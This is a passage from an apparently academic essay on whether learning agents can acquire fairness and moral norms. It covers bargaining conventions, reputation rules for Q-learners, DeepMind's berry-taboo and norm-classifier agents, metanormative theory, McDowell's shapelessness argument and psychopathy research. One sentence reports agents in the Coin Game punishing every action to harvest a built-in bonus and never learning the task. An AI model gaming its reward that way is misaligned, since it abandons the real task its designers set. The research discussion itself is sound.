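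*Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) comes closer to testing for fairness, because its players must first produce the good they divide. Each player chooses to shirk, work or toil, and if their combined effort is enough, they play the demand game over the result. A fair share depends on who did what, so claiming half is not always fair. With two groups, both worked equally and got equal shares in 20% of runs. In another 11%, one group worked harder and got correspondingly more, and in the remaining 69%, one group got less than its effort deserved. In a single population without groups, equal work for equal shares emerged 60% of the time.

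The researchers then let players adjust their claims to their partner's effort. Conventions that rewarded the groups unfairly still emerged in 56% of runs. But in about 9% of runs, one group contained both harder workers and slackers, and the other group learned to claim less from the harder workers and more from the slackers. Of all the behaviour in these models, this looks most like treating people according to what they deserve. Even so, as Cochran and O'Connor acknowledge, a pattern usually counts as a norm only if people believe they ought to follow it, and their models include no such belief.

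A pure predictor that saw only the claims would do no better. It would need records of how people responded, as in the fishing village, but agents like these never complain about getting 30.

### Fairness written into the reward

One way to make agents fairer is to penalize them for inequality. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues did this with reinforcement learners in social dilemmas, including a public goods game of the kind that researchers now also give to language models. They reduced an agent's reward when it earned less or more than the others, and found that this could improve cooperation.

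Such a change can reverse an agent's best choice in the demand game. Suppose an agent loses one point of reward for every point by which its partner's share exceeds its own. Accepting 30 while the partner takes 70 is now worth 30 − 40 = −10. A failed bargain is worth 0, because both agents get nothing and no penalty applies. The agent does better by claiming 50 and letting the bargain fail, so light agents with this reward would stop giving way.

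The designers decided that equal earnings would matter to these agents, so the agents only have to learn which actions keep earnings equal, though that can be difficult. The experiments therefore show how a concern for equality can affect a group of learners, but not whether learners would acquire that concern from dealing with each other.

### Rules for judging others

Reputation is another possible route to fair shares, and it leaves each agent's reward selfish. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those with good reputations, and a rule for judging conduct determines each agent's reputation. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) tested such rules on a majority of 45 agents and a minority of five. In each encounter, one agent could give up 1 point to give the other 10. This is a social dilemma because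 giving brings no immediate return.

The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table estimating how many points it would gain or lose by giving or refusing with four types of partner, defined by reputation (good or bad) and group (the agent's own or the other). Giving a gift lost the agent points, which lowered its estimate for giving. When an agent later received a gift, it credited the 10 points to the last action it had taken in a similar situation. The estimate for giving could therefore rise if giving earned the agent a reputation that attracted gifts.

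Four commonly studied rules differ only in how they judge each combination of act and partner. The last column gives results from *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), which tested these rules on a single population of 500 Q-learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Rule | Helping a good partner | Refusing a good partner | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner | Result with 500 learners |
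|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Only the two rules that worked let an agent refuse to help a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under Image Score and Shunning, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets the same bad reputation as one that betrays a cooperator. These results suggest a practical reason why people distinguish betrayal from retaliation.

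Chiva Gil found that cooperation spread quickly once enough agents helped only those with a good reputation. This threshold was lower under the Stern Judging rule than under Simple Standing, but whether the population reached it also depended on the details of the learning algorithm. Earlier studies had reached more pessimistic conclusions about reputation among reinforcement learners, and Chiva Gil attributes much of the difference to such details.

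Cooperation can also leave one group out. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's, so 1 means equality. Stern Judging produced high cooperation and high fairness. When they used Stern Judging within groups and Image Score between them, some populations did well on both measures, but often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation. The fairness measure compares the groups' payoffs, so an agent can contribute to a high score without representing fairness.

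In both studies, the researchers fixed the rule for judging behaviour, and the agents learned only how to act under it. The rule already separated betrayal from justified refusal, so an agent needed to know only whether its partner's label was good or bad, not what the partner had done to earn it. Chiva Gil plans to replace the central judge with agents that pass on messages, some possibly dishonest, about one another's behaviour. These agents would have to work out for themselves which bad reputations were deserved.

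## Foraging agents that learn to obey and enforce taboos

An agent in the reputation studies could punish a defector simply by keeping its own point. Most enforcement demands more of the enforcer, who has to notice the offence, confront the offender and perhaps risk a quarrel, while other people get most of the benefit. In the early 2020s, researchers at the AI company DeepMind built two kinds of agent that had to learn to enforce rules in this way.

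### Rules with no obvious use

Part of the inspiration was the puzzle that people can care a great deal about a rule even when breaking it causes no material harm. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if obeying it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. Its example of silly rules comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and fit them only with dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The others mock one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

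Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to ask why a group would keep silly rules even though they are a burden. In each encounter, one member is the possible victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander. The rule-breaker holds back only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members have to estimate that share from experience. Encounters over silly rules let them see who punishes without putting anyone at risk.

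In one test, 60% of the members were punishers, but everyone had become unsure of this. When 90% of encounters concerned silly rules, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 of their original 100 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for the members because they no longer benefited from staying. These benefits depended on silly rules placing little burden on members. In groups whose members were already confident about enforcement, the extra rules only left them worse off.

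### A poison that works a hundred steps later

The members of those groups knew all the rules and never had to learn how to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) asked whether a silly rule would also help agents that learn everything by trial and error. Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time shared a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. Each agent saw only the coloured pixels around it and could move, turn or fire a beam at another agent. At first it acted at random.

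Berries of 24 colours grew in this world, and there were enough that the agents did not have to compete for them. Each berry was worth 4 points, but the pink ones were poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, each further berry became worth only 1 point to it. By then it had eaten many others, so it could not easily tell which one had caused the loss. The training method probably made this harder. The agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a loss 100 steps away counted for only about 37% of its size. They also learned from stretches of 100 steps, which were too short to contain both the berry and its effect.

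A taboo can help by making the penalty come sooner. In populations with a taboo, an agent that ate a forbidden berry immediately appeared in a different colour to the others, but it could not see this mark itself. The mark disappeared once another agent punished the marked agent. The table gives the points for each event.

| Event | Agent that acts | Agent hit by the beam | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
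| Eating a berry while healthy | +4 | | +4 |
| Eating a berry once the poison has taken effect | +1 | | +1 |
| Firing at a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Firing at an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no taboos, so no agent carried a mark, and firing the beam always lost points. The second had a taboo on the poisonous berry. The third added a taboo on one harmless berry, with the same mark and the same payoffs.

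Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall. With either set of taboos, that time fell quickly. After the early stages of learning, groups with taboos also scored more in total than groups without them, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Each successful punishment takes 20 points from the group, and a poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so a punishment makes up for that loss only if it keeps agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned.

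For part of the training, groups with the additional, useless taboo did best. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and compared 15 populations of each kind. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, shows more clearly how long this lasted. The second taboo reduced poisoning throughout training but raised total reward only in the middle, perhaps because the group kept losing reward by enforcing a useless rule. The second taboo also seemed to make punishment more reliable. Some populations with only the useful taboo learned to punish accurately but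 later went back to firing at innocent agents, which did not happen in populations with both taboos.

### Practice in punishing

The agents learned to punish before they learned to obey, and the payoffs help explain why. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then got better at hunting down marked ones, and only then began to leave forbidden berries alone. Firing without looking for a mark raises an agent's score on average only if more than 57% of its targets are marked. An agent has little reason to obey until others can punish reliably. If we ignore the poison, a forbidden berry gains an agent 4 points and being punished loses it 35, so eating the berry raises its score on average as long as others punish fewer than about one offence in nine.

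A second taboo, against a harmless berry, gives the agents more practice in punishing. At first, agents eat berries of every colour, so forbidding two colours creates more offenders. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so this practice also improves enforcement of the useful taboo. Obedience does not transfer in this way, because an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden colour. Early in training, groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished more often than groups with one. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many colours were forbidden.

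Differences between populations also fit this explanation. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance in a sample of 15. The researchers also placed agents alone in an otherwise empty room with one object, where they could learn nothing further. Agents from populations with two taboos were more ready to fire at a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

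By this explanation, a second useful taboo should provide the same practice as a pointless one, and would also prevent some harm. Still, the experiment suggests that the practice alone can sometimes outweigh the drawbacks of a rule. In the 2020 version, this benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, because there were more kinds of berry or a longer delay, but the pattern was uneven.

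### Who pays the punisher?

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their agents a "hefty reward" for punishing acts that a fixed scheme already classed as wrong. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker could label an act unlawful, but private citizens enforced the law and could take an outlaw's property. The agents learned to obey and enforce a law, but neither the law nor the motive for enforcing it emerged from their interactions.

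That motive is hard to explain because punishment is itself a social dilemma. Everyone benefits if punishment deters cheats, but the burden falls on the punisher, so each agent does better by leaving punishment to others. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. A 15-point profit for each successful punishment removes this problem.

### Predicting what the group will punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents settle the content of the rules themselves. In one of their two games, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the patches, so the group benefits from choosing one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green.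 All of them would also rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour they chose. Agents can also freeze one another with a beam, and they have a selfish reason to do so because a frozen rival cannot take their berries.

Each agent has a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. It learns from a public record of every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. The classifier is a pure predictor, like the response predictor in the fishing village. The rest of the agent is a reinforcement learner that earns a bonus for zapping an agent when the classifier puts the chance of group disapproval at 50% or more, and receives a penalty twice as large for zapping any other agent. Nothing makes an act wrong in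 this environment except the group's tendency to punish it.

This produces a bandwagon effect. Zapping is nearly random at first, but agents that plant green might by chance get zapped slightly less than the rest. The classifiers then learn this pattern and the bonus reinforces it, so other colours become riskier to plant. Groups of these agents were more likely than groups of standard learners to settle on one crop, and they earned more. Zapping stayed at about the same level in this game and increased in the other, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The gains must therefore have come from changes in when and whom they zapped, rather than from less zapping.

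Some groups settled on blue, the one colour that no agent preferred. If they had grown the same number of red berries instead, half the agents would have got twice as much from each berry and the others would have lost nothing. But an agent that planted red while the others planted blue risked punishment and slowed the growth of the blue berries.

Vinitsky and colleagues also froze the classifiers after 50 million steps, because in tests on the pollution game, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got worse. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing what the group punishes, the classifiers no longer see examples of it and may stop classifying it as forbidden. Freezing prevents this, but frozen classifiers would keep predicting disapproval by the old standard if the payoffs changed, as they did when the village's fish ran short.

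A pure predictor with the same public record could learn to classify behaviour just as these agents do. It would lack their motive to punish, but the designers built that motive in, so the agents didn't acquire it by living together.

### Later attempts to do without the bonus

Later work has confirmed that punishment can support cooperation between reinforcement learners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared punishment by an agent's own partner with punishment by a third party. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but populations that used direct punishment earned more in total. The agents could also punish cooperators, which many earlier models had ruled out. They may have a motive to do so when partners are chosen by reputation, because punishing a rival can make that rival look worse.

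Researchers still have trouble giving agents a motive to punish. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing others directly rewards the punisher. But without a bonus for punishing, standard learners that could punish often failed to cooperate. The bonus could also backfire, as it did in the Coin Game. In this game, an agent earns 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents of Vinitsky's design ended up punishing every action, which earned them bonuses, and never learned to collect coins.

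Tang and colleagues' own agents learn to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce their own reward. They punish those actions even though punishing also lowers their reward. The punishment is more severe when the action is more harmful, and less frequent if earlier punishments have not worked. In the Coin Game, the two agents together earned 24.6 points, compared with 0.01 when the researchers removed the predictor. These agents get no reward for punishing, but a formula determines when they punish, so the researchers still built in their willingness to give up reward.

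Agents that draw up their own rules may not think of giving up some of their own resources to punish one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs and never proposed this. They did propose penalties, but always had an overseer or the simulation itself impose them. Rules that developed through an evolutionary process did include punishment by peers.

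Other researchers have relied more on prediction. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume most others share a set of norms and infer those norms from the others' behaviour. Newcomers can learn an existing population's norms this way, and groups that start with different beliefs can converge. *Normative Modules* (2024) reports that agents with a dedicated component for norms are quicker to identify which institution in their world has the authority to classify behaviour. Neither approach requires an agent to learn each rule by being punished for breaking it.

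### Two forbidden berries, one mark

The third of the four tests is whether a learner can tell a moral breach from a breach of an arbitrary norm. The berry agents show no sign of this. Breaking either taboo produces the same mark, and punishing either offence earns the same 15 points, so an enforcer gains nothing by telling them apart.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a machine might make the mistake of treating every enforced rule as equally important. It would do well in ordinary circumstances, but when it could not keep all the rules, it would break important ones as readily as silly ones. Suppose a berry agent can find only the two forbidden kinds. It should eat the harmless one, but there is little reason to expect that it would. The agents learned to avoid both kinds because of the beam, and agents without a taboo never discovered the effect of the poison.

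This experiment is also limited as a test of moral learning, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and there are enough berries for everyone. Hadfield-Menell defines an important rule as one that directly benefits someone else when it is followed, and the taboo on poison doesn't meet that definition. It is more like a rule about washing one's hands before dinner than a rule against stealing. So even an agent that could tell the two taboos apart would only have learned the difference between prudence and custom.

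Vinitsky's agents face a problem of living together, because one agent's planting affects everybody's crop. But their classifiers would learn a cruel rule as readily as a useful one if the group enforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

Tang's agents come closer to passing. They would have no reason to punish an agent for eating a harmless berry, since that doesn't reduce their reward. But an act can harm someone without wronging them. If an agent steals a coin and the owner takes it back, the thief loses reward too, and its predictor could classify the recovery as a defection.

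People who have to decide which rules to break in an emergency need to know how the taboo on the poisonous berry differs from the taboo on the harmless one. One could still object that the test draws too sharp a line, because *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it, which makes avoiding either berry equally normative. That definition works well for etiquette and much else that a newcomer has to learn, but it describes only what the two taboos have in common.

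Recent language models have trouble with an even simpler distinction, between a rule and a habit. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed models in a community with an arbitrary norm, a method also used in *NormGym* (2026). When the community's members also had habits that nobody enforced, the models copied both the norm and the habits, even when the researchers penalised them for copying the habits. Children copy pointless actions too, but according to Wynn and colleagues, they do so because they mistake the actions for norms, and they copy less when they have another explanation for the actions.

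### "It maximized the reward"

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that the field needs clearer criteria for calling a reinforcement learner's behaviour moral. They note that such an agent can offer no real justification for its actions beyond "it maximized the reward". They call this justification uninformative, and it would be equally true of an agent rewarded for theft.

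Knoks and Slavkovik take their criteria from metanormative theory, which studies what notions such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, law and self-interest. In one of their examples, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but could instead save a drowning child. Saving the child is the right thing to do overall, and the reason is that the child is in danger. The promise is a weaker reason to go to dinner, which explains why you may still feel you owe your friend an apology. They favour artificial agents whose overall verdicts can be explained by reasons of this kind.

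An ordinary reward signal is poorly suited to this because it is a single number, which can represent how good an action is but not the different respects in which it is good or bad. Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as maximising its own reward. For the sake of illustration, Knoks and Slavkovik take this literally and treat ordinary rewards as the agent's self-interest. They argue that morality needs its own reward function, because what is best for an agent can be morally wrong. They criticise a system that trained the video-game character Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. The rewards behind its supposedly ethical behaviour mixed penalties for eating ghosts with rewards for playing well, which left no separate moral standard for judging that behaviour.

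The berry agents don't meet this requirement either, because food, gains from punishing and losses from being punished are all added into one total reward. Vinitsky's agents get a separate bonus for punishing in line with the group, but it is added to the same total and rewards conformity whether or not the group is right.

Of the systems they examine, Knoks and Slavkovik are most favourable to one that gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values. The agent serves the highest value first, then the next, so it can have several distinct moral reasons for an action. But the ranking is fixed, whereas a promise may outweigh someone's welfare in one situation and not in another. The designers also count the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and let it outrank some of the others.

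A separate reward function can still have content that isn't moral. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. In one of the two possible states, killing them earns 3 points from what the problem's designers call the true ethical utility function. By Knoks and Slavkovik's analysis, killing is the morally best action in that state. They find the moral theory behind the example very odd, but their criterion doesn't exclude it. Similarly, a separate reward function for obeying taboos would reward avoiding the harmless berry as well as the poisonous one.

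The best reply to the complaint about maximising reward is that it confuses how an agent learned to act with what the agent is responding to. Human enforcement may have simple origins too. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much of it probably works because familiar behaviour makes onlookers feel good and therefore friendlier, and unfamiliar behaviour does the opposite. Yet people justify saving a child by pointing out that the child was drowning, not by describing the pleasures and pains that taught them to help others. If a reinforcement learner reliably helps others because they are in danger, including in situations unlike those in its training, that danger can justify its actions too.

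This reply seems right, and it means learning from reward does not by itself disqualify an agent. But the berry agents still do not qualify, because the fact they respond to is a coloured mark that matters to them only because it is worth 15 points. They also cannot comment on anyone's behaviour. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a response to Heyes, raises the question of whether obeying and enforcing are enough for full normativity or whether such commentary is also necessary.

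Behaviour could still reveal more about what the agents have learned. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone follows a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. For the berry agents, researchers could disable the beam and let training continue. The agents would probably start eating the harmless berry again, rightly, since it is worth 4 points and hurts nobody, but they would probably go back to the poisonous one as well.

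## Outsiders who do not share the concern: McDowell's argument and the evidence from psychopathy

The berry agents could recognise an offender by the coloured mark the game put on it, but people who call an act cruel have no such mark to go by. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that cruel acts may have nothing in common that one could pick out without understanding why people object to cruelty. If so, a learner that attends only to the physical details of acts will misjudge new ones, however many examples it has seen.

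McDowell's argument covers value words in general, but much of the later debate concerns "thick" concepts, such as cruel, tactful and selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes these as somehow combining evaluation with description. You learn very little about an act from hearing that it was bad, but if you hear that it was selfish, you also learn that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's.

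### The argument in steps

McDowell opposes non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that non-cognitivists divide the use of a value word into two parts, noticing a feature of the world and then taking an attitude to it. McDowell argues against this division roughly as follows.

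1. Suppose the division is always possible. Then people who call an act cruel have noticed some feature that one can describe without evaluating anything, and they condemn the act for it.
2. An outsider could learn to notice the same feature, and so learn which acts people call cruel, without trying to understand why they condemn them.
3. But the acts that people call cruel may share no such feature.
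4. In that case, the outsider could not tell which new acts people would call cruel, however long the list of old ones.
5. So the division may not always be possible. To see why these acts belong together, one may have to understand the point of calling them cruel.

The third step is now known as the shapelessness thesis. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a spinal tap isn't, even though it hurts. An outsider who took "cruel" to mean "causing pain" would wrongly call a spinal tap cruel. Croom's example is courage, which one might describe as strength and determination in the face of conflict, but that description also fits a man who slaps crying babies so that he can read in peace.

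Most moral philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. McDowell points out that this doesn't guarantee a pattern for the outsider to find, because the difference between a cruel act and a harmless one need not be the same each time. But his point only shows that shapelessness is possible. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, finds no conclusive argument for or against the shapelessness thesis.

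### Understanding a concern and having it

McDowell's outsider doesn't try to understand why people admire courage or condemn cruelty. But someone could come to understand this without sharing the admiration or the condemnation. Many atheists, for example, reject the values behind the word "blasphemous". An atheist with devout neighbours might still predict quite accurately which new jokes they will find blasphemous, by working out what they hold sacred and what they would take as an insult to it.

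If understanding is enough, the argument threatens pure predictors much less. A predictor would need an accurate model of what people care about, but it would not have to care about anything itself. Croom seems to require more, since on his reading mastery of moral concepts takes a moral upbringing and a shared perspective. This stronger claim is harder to defend. Perhaps the atheist can predict the neighbours only because atheists also have things they would hate to see mocked, but that would show only that people use their own concerns to understand other people's, not that there is no other way to do it.

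Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, defines an outsider more strictly. Real anthropologists draw on their own values to imagine themselves in the place of the people they study. Kirchin argues that an outsider who does this is becoming an insider, so her success would not show that anyone can capture the concept from outside. On this definition, the atheist isn't a true outsider, and a language model trained on what people say about their values may not be one either.

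### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply to claims of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* by pointing out that people do learn moral words. A child hears people apply "cruel" to a limited number of acts and can then apply it to new ones, mostly in agreement with everyone else. It would be hard to explain how a finite creature could do this if the acts had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

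An example from Jackson, Pettit and Smith shows how much moral judgements depend on ordinary descriptive information. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that keeping it would have cost a life, then return to our first judgement when we learn that breaking it cost many more lives. In a similar example from Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child is cruel, but kind if it protects her teeth, though sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Defenders of shapelessness take such reversals as a sign that no description will ever cover all the cases, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith take them as a sign that descriptions determine our verdicts.

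McDowell's defenders can accept that there is a pattern but insist that only someone within the practice can see it. On this view, the feature that cruel acts share is their cruelty, and a child learns to see it by understanding what is bad about such acts.

This reply has some force because examples alone do not determine how to sort new cases. Suppose acts differed in only ten yes-or-no features, so that there were 1,024 kinds of act. A child who had heard verdicts on 100 of them could still sort the other 924 in 2<sup>924</sup> ways, yet children end up with much the same sorting. Something besides the examples must steer them, and their shared concern about being hurt or humiliated is a plausible candidate. McDowell thinks that even in arithmetic, continuing a series of numbers correctly depends on inclinations that people acquire as they learn the rule.

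This explains how people might learn the word, but it doesn't show that an outsider couldn't detect the pattern. Whatever guides the child, a finite brain turns sights and sounds into verdicts, so some rule connects them, though it might be very long and look like a jumble to anyone without human reactions. Humour may be similar. A person who found nothing funny would struggle to say what good jokes have in common, but might learn to predict laughter from enough recordings of audiences.

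Kirchin asks how many ways there are for an act to be kind. If there were only five, or even 20,005, an outsider could in principle list them all. The list would be impossible to complete only if there were infinitely many. Kirchin agrees with McDowell that thick concepts do not split into evaluation and description, but the only support he finds for infinitely many ways is examples like the chocolate, which mainly persuade people who already expect such concepts to resist description. For an actual learner, though, a very large finite number could be almost as bad, because most of the ways might never appear in its training.

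### What shapelessness does and does not establish

Roberts shows that later writers overestimate how much McDowell's example of the outsider refutes. On the simplest analysis of the word "tactful", a tactful act has a certain non-evaluative feature and is good because of it, and every act with that feature is tactful. An outsider could then apply the word correctly just by looking for the feature, so if outsiders can't do this, the analysis is wrong.

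But other analyses that also split the concept into evaluation and description survive McDowell's argument. On one, the feature makes an act good in some contexts but not in others, and no rule determines which. On another, tactful acts do follow a complete non-evaluative pattern, but the pattern is not part of the word's meaning. The meaning might include only that tact has to do with other people's feelings, with the rest left to judgement. Interrupting someone is usually rude, but it can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. On this second analysis, an outsider could in theory find the pattern but would be very unlikely to.

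A human outsider would probably fail to find the pattern whether it is absent or just very hard to find, so their failure doesn't show which is true. The difference matters a great deal for machine learning, because a machine that compares millions of examples might find the pattern if it exists.

Väyrynen doubts that any of this is special to values. It is also hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the notion of pain, and some biological terms for bodily structures may be hard to define in other terms. Even "horse" is notoriously difficult to define. Väyrynen argues that such examples show, at most, that one cannot reduce cruelty to something described without the word "cruel". This seems right, and it weakens the case against predictors, because the difficulty of defining "horse" does not imply that only people who care about horses can learn to recognise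 one.

Some value words may also be quite easy to describe once we fix the context. What counts as selfish varies between conversations. But suppose a context settles how strongly people must prefer their own happiness to a greater happiness for others before they count as selfish. Then everyone past that threshold has something in common that we can describe without the word "selfish". Väyrynen thinks many value words work this way. A predictor might therefore make mistakes because it has misjudged the context, even if it understands the concept well.

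### What a successful predictor would show

A predictor could face two tests. In the first, it sees only descriptions of acts, without evaluative words, each labeled by whether people called the act cruel. This puts it in the position of McDowell's outsider. In the second, it learns from ordinary text, in which people also complain, make excuses and explain what upset them. The table shows what accurate predictions about new cases would mean for four versions of the argument.

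| Claim | Success after training on plain descriptions | Success after training on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "cruel" contains no non-evaluative formula | No evidence against it | No evidence against it |
| No non-evaluative pattern unites cruel acts | Evidence against it | Weaker evidence, because the text includes evaluations |
| Prediction requires understanding the point of the word | Evidence against it, unless the predictor worked out the point | Little evidence, because the text explains the point |
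| Prediction requires sharing the concern | Strong evidence against it | Strong evidence against it |

Evidence against the second claim can never be complete, because the claim covers every possible case of cruelty and a test covers only some. But a trained predictor is a finite program, and if it works from plain descriptions, it amounts to a non-evaluative rule for the cases it gets right. A defender of shapelessness could answer that a rule made of millions of numbers doesn't capture a real similarity between the acts. Kirchin also notes that an outsider could produce a correct list by chance, but chance is not a serious explanation for success on thousands of varied cases.

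The third claim may become untestable. If a predictor fails, the claim's defenders can say it lacked understanding, and if it succeeds, they can say it must have acquired some. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide before the test what else a predictor with understanding should be able to do. In the fishing village, for example, a predictor that understood why people punish the largest catches should expect them to punish slightly smaller ones when fish are scarce. Kirchin thinks it unfair to demand that an outsider also explain why each act belongs on the list, since the challenge was to manage without evaluative understanding.

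The fourth claim most directly favours interacting agents, and it is also the easiest to refute, because a single accurate predictor that cares about nobody would be enough. Experiments that probe language models for moral distinctions are relevant to this claim. Some people may also come close to knowing what others condemn without caring much about it themselves.

### People who may know without caring

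Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and empathy, manipulation of others, and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Researchers who study offenders usually measure it with a checklist scored from an interview and official records. Railton treats psychopathy as a case in which ethical and social competence fail together. If moral categories depend on concern for others, people with psychopathy should have trouble telling moral wrongs from other breaches of rules.

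Psychologists have tested this with a task that Elliot Turiel and others developed for children. Participants hear about moral transgressions, such as hitting another child, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. They say whether each act is wrong and why, how serious it is, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. The task is a version of the third of the four tests.

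James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, gave this task to ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals and ten other patients. The comparison group drew the usual distinction, but the psychopathic group treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, saying that they would be wrong even with permission. Blair had expected the psychopathic group to make the opposite error and treat moral wrongs as breaches of convention. Those patients were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when they explained why an act was wrong.

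Blair suggested that the patients wanted to show that their treatment was working. Someone who hopes for release has a reason to condemn everything, whether or not they see the distinction. The study therefore can't show whether the psychopathic patients lacked the distinction or hid it. With only ten people in each group, even a large difference between the groups is uncertain.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, made this strategy useless by telling participants that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, meaning acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them. Participants had to say which ones these were, so anyone who condemned everything would get only half of the answers right. Among 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, the total psychopathy score did not predict performance,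 though IQ and some narrower components of psychopathy did help to explain it. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

The new format removed one problem but introduced another, because participants who know that half the acts belong in each group can try to work out which ones other people would call moral wrongs. A pure predictor could do this too, since it only requires predicting other people's judgments. A good score therefore shows that offenders with psychopathy know which acts others consider moral wrongs, but not that they would make the distinction themselves without being told it exists.

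Later evidence also suggests that any deficit in judgement is small. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and titled their paper *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with more than 4,000 participants in total. People with higher psychopathy scores gave somewhat more unusual answers to dilemmas and did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning, but the correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.2, which means they accounted for at most 4% of the variation between people.

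On this evidence, weak concern seems to reduce the influence of moral categories on conduct more than it damages the categories themselves. But most of the acts in these tasks are familiar, and people can learn from others that hitting is wrong without grasping the point of "wrong". McDowell's argument is about new cases. A better test would use acts like the forgotten invitation, where the harm is easy to miss, or the spinal tap, where the harm is obvious but wrongs nobody. If people with psychopathy did badly on these but well on familiar acts, that would suggest that concern helps people extend the category to new cases. Blair's finding that psychopathic patients said less about victims is some reason to expect this, though those patients may have chosen their answers to please.

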